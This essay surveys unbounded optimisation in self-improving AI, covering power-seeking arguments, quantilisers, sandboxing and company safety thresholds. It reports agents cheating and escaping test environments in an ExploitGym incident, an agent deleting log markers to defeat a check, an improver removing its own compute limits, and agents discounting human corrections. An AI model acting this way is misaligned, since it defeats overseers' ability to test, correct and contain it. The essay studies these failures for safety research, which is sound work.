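An agent that keeps its original goals can still do harm by pursuing them too far. Writers on AI often call such optimisation "unbounded", a word that covers three separate properties:

- An open-ended goal has no point at which enough is enough, like "make as much money as possible".
- An unlimited search has no fixed budget of time, computing power or attempts.
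- Unrestricted self-modification lets a system change any part of itself, including its evaluator and its improver.

A system can have an unlimited goal, an unlimited search or unlimited freedom to change its own code without having the other two. A shop's pricing program may aim for the highest possible profit but have one second to set each price and no access to its own code. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers so that it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem. That goal has a clear end, and the machine need not change its own code, but nothing limits the resources it uses in its search. A coding assistant could be free to rewrite all its own files but have only 40 tests to pass and ten edits in which to pass them.

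A goal with a clear end can still justify endless effort. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, gives the example of an agent that gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars adds no utility, but the agent can never be certain that the first one is pink. Suppose each inspection halves the remaining chance of a mistake. The probability of success then rises from 0.999 to 0.9995 to 0.99975 but never reaches 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility will keep inspecting as long as it can.

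### The argument from instrumental convergence

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would end up wanting many of the same things. This is called instrumental convergence.

1. An agent has an open-ended goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems.
2. With more computing power, money or skill, it could achieve more of that goal.
3. If someone switched it off, it would achieve no more.
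4. Neither point depends on what the goal is.
5. So almost any such agent has a reason to gather resources, improve itself and avoid interruption.

Self-improvement is on the list, so if the argument is right, a capable agent would try to improve itself even if nobody had built it to do so.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea more precise by treating an unknown goal as one drawn at random. Suppose being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others. The agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so staying on is better for three-quarters of possible goals. If staying on left 99 outcomes open instead of three, it would be better for 99 percent of possible goals.

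However, Tarsney also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power. If money opens up one set of outcomes and information another, the better choice depends on the goal. The prediction is more reliable for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an option that leaves almost every outcome open is attractive whatever the goal. That makes the argument more informative about a future superintelligence than about a coding assistant. Developers also don't draw goals at random, so the fractions above are not the odds for any real system.

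### Would agents act on it?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Neither of the first two claims implies the one after it. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The catastrophic version of the argument therefore depends on an agent that cares very little about anything that would hold it back.

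Flawed training might produce an AI that pursues its goal without limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more drug trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. He argues that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes, and that the known cases of goals going wrong are far milder and often involve very simple systems.

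GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, because a model's written response to a plan may differ from its behaviour when a score depends on the result. The misevolution experiments also found that routine updates can remove a model's initial caution. Tarsney replies that if agents tend to seek power by default, developers can't be extremely sure before release that training has removed the tendency. But Tarsney is undecided about how much weight the whole argument deserves, because giving AI agents the right goals may turn out to be easy.

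Another objection is that today's systems may not pursue goals in this way. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested language-model agents with realistic files, tools, logs and written policies, running 168 trials per model. The agents broke instructions for instrumental reasons relatively rarely, and not necessarily as part of a plan against anyone. Other tests score only what a model writes about situations such as an impending shutdown. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a high score on such a test does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way in other contexts.

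In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in OpenAI's testing of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were, by mistake, impossible to complete honestly. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of the test environment. Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents did many things for broad reasons rather than for a particular cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group.

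These agents had not been given an open-ended goal, but an impossible task has no end point either, so an agent that keeps trying has a use for almost any extra resource. The incident is good evidence that current agents can seek general-purpose capabilities without being asked to. It is much weaker evidence for Thorstad's third claim, because breaking out of a test is far from disempowering humanity.

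### When an agent outgrows its evidence

Unrestricted self-modification can cause trouble even if the agent's only goal is accurate prediction. Suppose the coding assistant uses the length of a repair to predict whether a reviewer will accept it. It fits a polynomial of degree d to the results of 20 past repairs, all of different lengths, and predicts "accepted" wherever the polynomial is above zero.

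A straight line crosses zero at most once, which gives a rule like "short repairs pass". A polynomial of degree d can cross zero up to d times, so a higher degree allows more complicated rules. At degree 19, the curve can match any pattern of 20 results, even one produced by tossing a coin. A perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that the rule will work on the next repair.

The capacity, or VC dimension, of a family of rules is the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For these curves, it is d + 1.

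Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider an agent that can keep changing the family of rules it chooses from. If the rules are polynomial curves, raising the degree by one never makes the best fit to the existing data worse, since the larger family contains every curve in the smaller one. Each increase may therefore look like progress, even as the family becomes too large for the data to support a reliable choice.

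Their main theorem concerns all the rules that the agent could ever reach, given the way it accepts edits. It states that learning is guaranteed to work if and only if this whole set has a finite capacity. "Guaranteed" means that for any accuracy and confidence short of certainty, some number of examples is enough, whatever the source of the examples. If the capacity is at most K and there are m examples, then, leaving out constant factors, the measured error differs from the true error by at most about

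√((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 1,300 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 0.10 for a capacity of 10 and 0.28 for a capacity of 100. For a capacity of 1,300 it is 1.0, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the capacity has no limit, no number of examples is enough.

Limiting the capacity of each version of the agent separately does not help. An agent that is a single fixed rule at every step has zero capacity each time, but the set of rules it might become can still have unlimited capacity.

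The theorem doesn't imply that an agent will cross this boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that one will if it values capacity for its own sake and can always add more without worsening its fit. An assistant that cared only about fitting its 20 repairs would stop by degree 19, when it had nothing left to gain.

Real computers also have finite memory, so their capacity is never unlimited. A frozen model with a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can behave in no more ways than there are prompts, which keeps its capacity below about 16,700. The same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 430 billion for a model with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each. Both numbers are far too high to guarantee anything for a system that tests its edits on a few hundred tasks. A system can still work well without the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks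 often do much better on new data than worst-case theory would suggest.

One proposed safeguard is for an agent to accept an edit only if it stays within a fixed capacity limit and lowers the error on separate validation data by a wide enough margin to ensure that the true error falls by some minimum amount. If that minimum is 2 percentage points, an agent that starts with an error rate of 30 percent and could at best reach 10 percent can make no more than ten edits. The guarantee assumes that the examples come independently from a source that doesn't change, which is often untrue of an agent at work. It also fails if the agent can edit the rule for accepting edits.

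### An agent that stops responding to correction

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that self-modification can also make an agent harder to correct. Suppose an agent learns from a weighted mix of task scores and human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its scores, an edit that gives corrections less weight will look like an improvement. After enough such edits, people can still correct the agent and its update procedure will still run, but the corrections will hardly change what it does.

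The agent might also discard concepts that its tasks don't require, such as consent, and then be unable to learn a general lesson about them. Or it might adopt a rule for approving edits to itself that rules out any edit that would make it easier to correct. All of this can happen without the agent wanting to resist correction, unlike when an agent protects its goals because it foresees what a correction would do to them. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because the agent can still do its job well.

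The experimental support is slight. The researchers trained one version of a small classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. The two scored 91.7 and 91.5 percent on ordinary test data. After the same small correction, the limited version gained 0.0050 on related cases and the other gained 0.0044. Both figures have a margin of more than 0.003 either way, so the difference could easily be chance. Neither version edited itself, and the researchers describe the study as a toy illustration.

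### Stopping at "good enough"

If maximising is the problem, an agent could instead satisfice, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. For the pink car, it might accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. A quick coat of paint would then be enough, and the agent would not need to keep inspecting the car.

But a plan to seize the paint factory and post guards around the car would also satisfy the rule if it gave a 99.999999 percent chance of success. The rule requires a minimum result but doesn't limit effort or side effects. Telling the agent to minimise side effects as well doesn't solve this, because it would again be optimising without a limit and might do strange things to get them as close to zero as possible.

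Armstrong (2011) points out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a maximiser would get at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. A satisficer that can modify itself may therefore reach its target most easily by becoming a maximiser, especially if the alternative is a complicated plan.

A reader gave an example in which the change is necessary. A satisficer wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer would accept the 9, since that meets its target, so before the toss it can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser before the toss.

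Other readers objected that an agent could plan all its moves in advance and stick to the plan without rewriting itself. It could, but in this game it would then behave exactly as a maximiser does. They also objected that a satisficer already on course to reach its target has no reason to change. It has no reason to avoid changing either, so the outcome depends on how it chooses between acceptable options, which the definition doesn't specify.

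### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, a rule that limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea.

1. Take a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the repairs that human engineers write.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q.
4. Pick one of these at random, in the same proportions as they ordinarily occur.

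With q = 1, the agent simply imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser.

Cutting the choice to a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If p(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, P(a) the quantiliser's probability and c(a) the harm the action does, then

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary amount. With q = 0.1, that is ten times. The rule works without anyone knowing which actions are harmful, and Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

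The table applies it to the five kinds of repair discussed earlier, where the evaluator gave its highest scores to repairs that cheated on the tests. Of the ordinary repairs, 4 percent cheat.

| q | Repairs that cheat | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.69 |
| 0.04 | 100% | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.25 |

This is close to the worst case, because the evaluator ranks every cheating repair above every honest one. Cheating therefore rises by the full factor of 1/q until no honest repairs are left to pick. Still, at q = 0.2 the quantiliser's true reward exceeds the 0.68 from picking the best of eight repairs.

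### Where the guarantee fails

Finding the best value of q in that table requires knowing the true reward, which designers don't know. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also ask where a trustworthy distribution of ordinary actions would come from. If one ordinary action in 1,000 is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could choose a disastrous action one time in 100.

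The guarantee also assumes that an action's unmeasured effects can only be harmful. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that assumption. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because a quantiliser could multiply the unmeasured harms of ordinary behaviour while losing the unmeasured benefits that offset them. If unmeasured losses have a known limit, maximising may be the better choice.

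Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total for q = 0.1 is still at most ten times the ordinary amount. But some harm comes only from a particular combination, such as three edits that are each harmless alone. If the agent quantilises each edit separately, that combination can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it ordinarily would be. An improvement loop involves a long series of connected choices like these.

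Opinions differ on what happens when a quantiliser can modify itself. MIRI notes that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilise. A quantiliser will rarely hand control to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre by ordinary standards. Demski and Garrabrant reply that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its own method when it improves itself or builds a successor.

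For a coding agent, the second view seems closer to the truth. Changing "pick one of the good candidates at random" to "pick the best candidate" is a one-line edit that any engineer might suggest. Suppose 1 percent of ordinary edits make a change like this, and they rank above all others because their expected gains are the largest. With q = 0.1, the agent has a one in ten chance of making such an edit at each update. After 20 updates, the chance that it is still a quantiliser is 12 percent.

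*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that making agents optimise less strongly would probably not be worthwhile, because it would weaken their planning and execution generally. The paper also describes training agents only on results within a short period. This does not encourage elaborate long-term schemes, and performance over shorter periods need not suffer. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this kind of training, combined with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, prevented language-model agents from learning cheats that take several steps. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a more radical approach, in which a goal consists only of constraints to satisfy and the agent has no objective to maximise.

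## How can self-improvement be limited and checked?

A limit does little good if the system can remove it, as STOP's improver removed the computing limits in its own prompt. AI companies have a similar problem, because they write their own safety thresholds, judge whether they have crossed them and can revise them afterwards.

### Limits on a single system

The simplest way to limit self-improvement is to restrict what the system can edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could change only its own Python code. It ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limited its network access and kept it from altering the host computer. The Hyperagents experiments used similar containers with no general access to outside networks. If an agent in such a container writes a tool that deletes the wrong folder, the tool destroys only a copy.

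However, edits permitted inside a sandbox can still be harmful. The DGM agent that defeated the hallucination check by removing its log markers changed only code it was allowed to change. Agents can also escape from sandboxes, as OpenAI found when hundreds broke out of the ExploitGym tests.

If a system cannot modify its evaluator, it cannot raise its score by making the tests easier. The evidence that the evaluator uses needs the same protection. If a program outside the sandbox had recorded the DGM's tool calls, the agent would have gained nothing by deleting the markers.

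But protecting an evaluator from changes also preserves its mistakes. In one of Wahi's loops, a wrong label led an optimiser to delete the tax rules from an agent's prompt, and locking the label would have kept the error. Someone outside the loop therefore needs the power to correct the tests. After each correction, they should rescore older versions of the system, because scores from different tests are not comparable.

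Researchers disagree about whether this protection should be permanent. In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues say that a fixed evaluation and a fixed rule for choosing parents make their experiments safer and more stable. They also list both as limitations and suggest that future systems could edit them. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues instead propose exploring a part of the system that nothing can modify and that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

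Hidden tests catch a system that has learned its practice tasks but not the underlying skill. In the Hyperagents experiments, neither agent could see the final test tasks. The researchers note that this keeps the answers from leaking but does not stop the agents from gaming the practice score. The final test won't expose such gaming if the same trick also raises the final score. A judge model that overrates certain phrases will probably overrate them on hidden tasks too, so the final test needs a different kind of scorer.

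Hidden tests also become less reliable when a team repeatedly uses them to choose between versions. Suppose a team uses 400 hidden tasks to choose among 100 versions, none of them better than the original. If the standard deviation of the difference per task is 0.4, the formula from Giummarra and colleagues gives the highest-scoring version an illusory gain of about 6 points. Comparing just one finished version with the original avoids this bias.

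A budget limits how long a search has to find flaws in the score. It would have helped in the earlier example with five kinds of repair, where a small search did much better than a large one. But choosing the right budget would have required knowing the true reward, and quantilisers have the same difficulty. A budget also doesn't help if the evaluator overrates a common bad answer.

Both systems had a time limit on each execution, and the Hyperagents containers also limited memory and computing power. Such limits stop a runaway program, but a loop of short steps that use few resources can still keep optimising for months.

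### Approval and rollback

A person who approves each change can catch harm that no test measures, but this is practical only if changes arrive slowly. An engineer who spends 20 minutes on each edit can review 24 in an eight-hour day. The DGM produced 80 agents in about two weeks, fewer than six a day, so one engineer could have read every edit. A loop that produced 600 edits a day would need 25 engineers, or some way of deciding which edits to skip.

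Reviewers also miss some harmful edits. If a long run contains 20 harmful edits and a reviewer has a 95 percent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent. Reviewers should probably look hardest at edits to the improver, even one-sentence edits to its prompt.

The Hyperagents paper warns that self-modifying systems could change far faster than people can audit them, and that current safeguards may become infeasible as the systems grow more capable. Anthropic already has a mild form of this problem, because Claude writes code faster than the company's staff can review it.

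If a bad change gets through, people can restore an earlier version, provided they notice the problem and the system cannot alter the saved copies. Going back one version might not be enough, because that version may have the same fault. With a record of each version's origins and changes, researchers can trace a fault to the edit that introduced it and discard all the descendants that inherited it. The DGM's archive, for example, recorded each agent's parent, code changes and scores.

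Safety can also decline gradually, as it did when Absolute Zero retrained its models, so developers need to compare each new version with the original as well as with the version it was built from.

Restoring an earlier version of a system does not undo an email it has sent or a file it has leaked. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers avoided this problem by never using the evolved agents on real projects, but a company that is improving its own product cannot keep it out of real use.

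### What the company thresholds measure

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name levels of capability that would call for stronger precautions. This section compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the version that took effect on 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). All three cover AI-driven research, but they measure it differently.

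| Company | Level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research threshold | Progress in capabilities is, or will be, twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI | High | The effect is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
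| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | The use of AI makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's High level concerns the help each researcher gets, so a company could reach it well before its overall progress doubled. Its Critical level, if judged by speed alone, comes much later than Anthropic's threshold. A company might count a fivefold speed-up as sustained only after three months, by which time it would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The alternative condition for Critical, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but only if there is a good test for one.

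Google DeepMind doesn't define its acceleration level with a number. The company can therefore react to a worrying increase that is less than twofold, but it is hard for an outsider to say that the company has reached the level.

The frameworks also differ in the responses they require. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability levels for AI research. This matters because a model can speed up a company's research even if the company never sells the model.

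In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic also made a firm commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review.

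### Anthropic and its doubling test

Cotra summarises the July test as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic had already clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out that the wording about a doubled rate of progress could be clearer.

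The first condition can give early warning because an expectation is enough to meet it. But it concerns the pace of progress, and Cotra roughly estimates that doubling that pace takes about ten times as much research labour, so a company could automate a large part of its research without reaching the threshold. The second condition is easier to meet because the explanation only has to be plausible.

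Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026. In August, it said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

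On 5 November, METR published its assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic, along with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, while the risk depends on what the models could and would do.

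Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before this amendment, Anthropic had said in the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research programme.

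Much of the delay came from uncertainty about the size of the acceleration. METR thought it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the data could neither establish nor rule out a doubling. If a company must act unless it can show that it is below the threshold, Anthropic should have acted by August. If a company need act only once the evidence shows that it is above the threshold, Anthropic could have waited longer than it did. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for certainty uses up the time the warning was supposed to provide.

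### Who checks the company?

Anthropic's August report still rated the risk from automated research as "low". But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, says the company was less sure of this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once models score near the maximum, a test can no longer measure how much better the next model is. The judgement then depends more on staff estimates and internal trends, which are hard for outsiders to check.

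The report also shows that a company can overlook its own failures. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, which automatically filter dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the amount of unflattering detail as a moderately good sign, but a company can't disclose failures it hasn't found.

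Outside review has had some effect. In May, METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. METR then published an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the report. For the October assessment, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and had the right to disclose when Anthropic had removed evidence and whether a finding depended on that evidence.

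Because of that right, readers know where the gaps are, but they cannot check what is missing. Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the evidence could help its competitors, is legitimate but also convenient for the company. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A confidential government review would let someone independent check the findings without revealing the methods to competitors.

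Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic will accept resident evaluators even if no other company does, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A threshold that triggers a report may then be the most a single company can be expected to impose on itself.

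### Restrictions on outside researchers

A developer can also limit the help its models give to people building other AI systems. Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5's help with AI research, and critics objected that users could not see the restrictions.

The objection matters for measurement as well as fairness. Suppose a university team runs a swap test between two improvers, one of which uses a model with a hidden restriction. If that improver does worse, the team cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or the restriction suppressed it. A visible refusal would at least let the team exclude the affected tasks. An evaluator judging how close a model is to automating research would have the same problem and could underestimate the model.

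A developer could announce that a restriction exists, and mark the affected answers, while keeping the rules that trigger it secret. The reason for secrecy is that people who know exactly where a restriction applies can look for ways round it.

Restrictions on customers also do not apply to the developer itself, so they may slow competitors and small laboratories while the company with the strongest model keeps using it to build the next one.

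### Proposals to slow the loop

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown that governments and rival companies could verify. It said it would take part if its competitors verifiably did too. The condition matters because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to another.

Compliance with limits on self-improvement would be hard to verify, and much harder for some activities than others. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, so inspectors with access to data centres might detect it. Research on algorithms would be harder to detect because it can use small experiments and ordinary-looking agents. If a pause covered only large training runs, agents could keep finding better methods during it, and the first run afterwards could use all of them at once.

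On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be useful even to people who disagree about when to slow down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation to put the idea into practice at the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

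The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on cycles getting shorter, and the wait limits how short they can get. In Eth and Davidson's example of a two-month training run that gets a quarter shorter each time, ten runs take about seven and a half months. With a 60-day wait between runs, they would take about 26 months. However fast training became, a developer could complete at most about six cycles a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

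The rule limits the number of cycles but not the gain in each one. Its effect also depends on what counts as "much stronger", because a developer could release a series of models that each fall just short of the definition. Measuring the total improvement since the last full review, rather than since the last model, would close this loophole. The older model could still keep doing research during the wait.

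The proposed wait may also be too short for some tests. METR's work at Anthropic lasted 78 days, about as long as the proposed wait, and mainly addressed how fast the company was progressing. Testing whether a new model would sabotage its successor might take longer. A fixed wait gives testers a deadline, but the power to block training if they find a problem or cannot finish may matter more.

### Too little, or a gift to the leaders?

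People who want a full halt think pacing lets too much of the race continue. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so governments should agree internationally to stop its development. On this view, a 60-day wait for each model would delay the disaster but not prevent it. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, is relying on tests and safeguards improving fast enough to make each further step acceptable.

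The disagreement depends largely on how well tests can detect dangerous models. If evaluators could detect them reliably, a series of waits would work much like a halt whenever one was necessary. But if a dangerous model can pass every available test, the waits would end on schedule and development would continue. The evidence on hidden cheating and altered logs gives reason to doubt that current tests are good enough, though a halt would also have to be verified, and for much longer.

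David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, since large developers helped shape the proposals and can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

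The parts of the plan would affect frontier companies differently. A wait that applies only to a much stronger model mainly disadvantages them, because it gives their competitors up to three months to catch up. Assessment rules could favour them if the rules applied to every developer regardless of size. Anthropic's motives cannot be inferred from its insistence on industry-wide rules, since a company would ask for them whether it sincerely feared the race or wanted to burden its rivals. Legislators can address most of the risk of favouring frontier companies by tying the duties to a model's capabilities and having people whom the developers neither choose nor pay decide when a model has reached the threshold.
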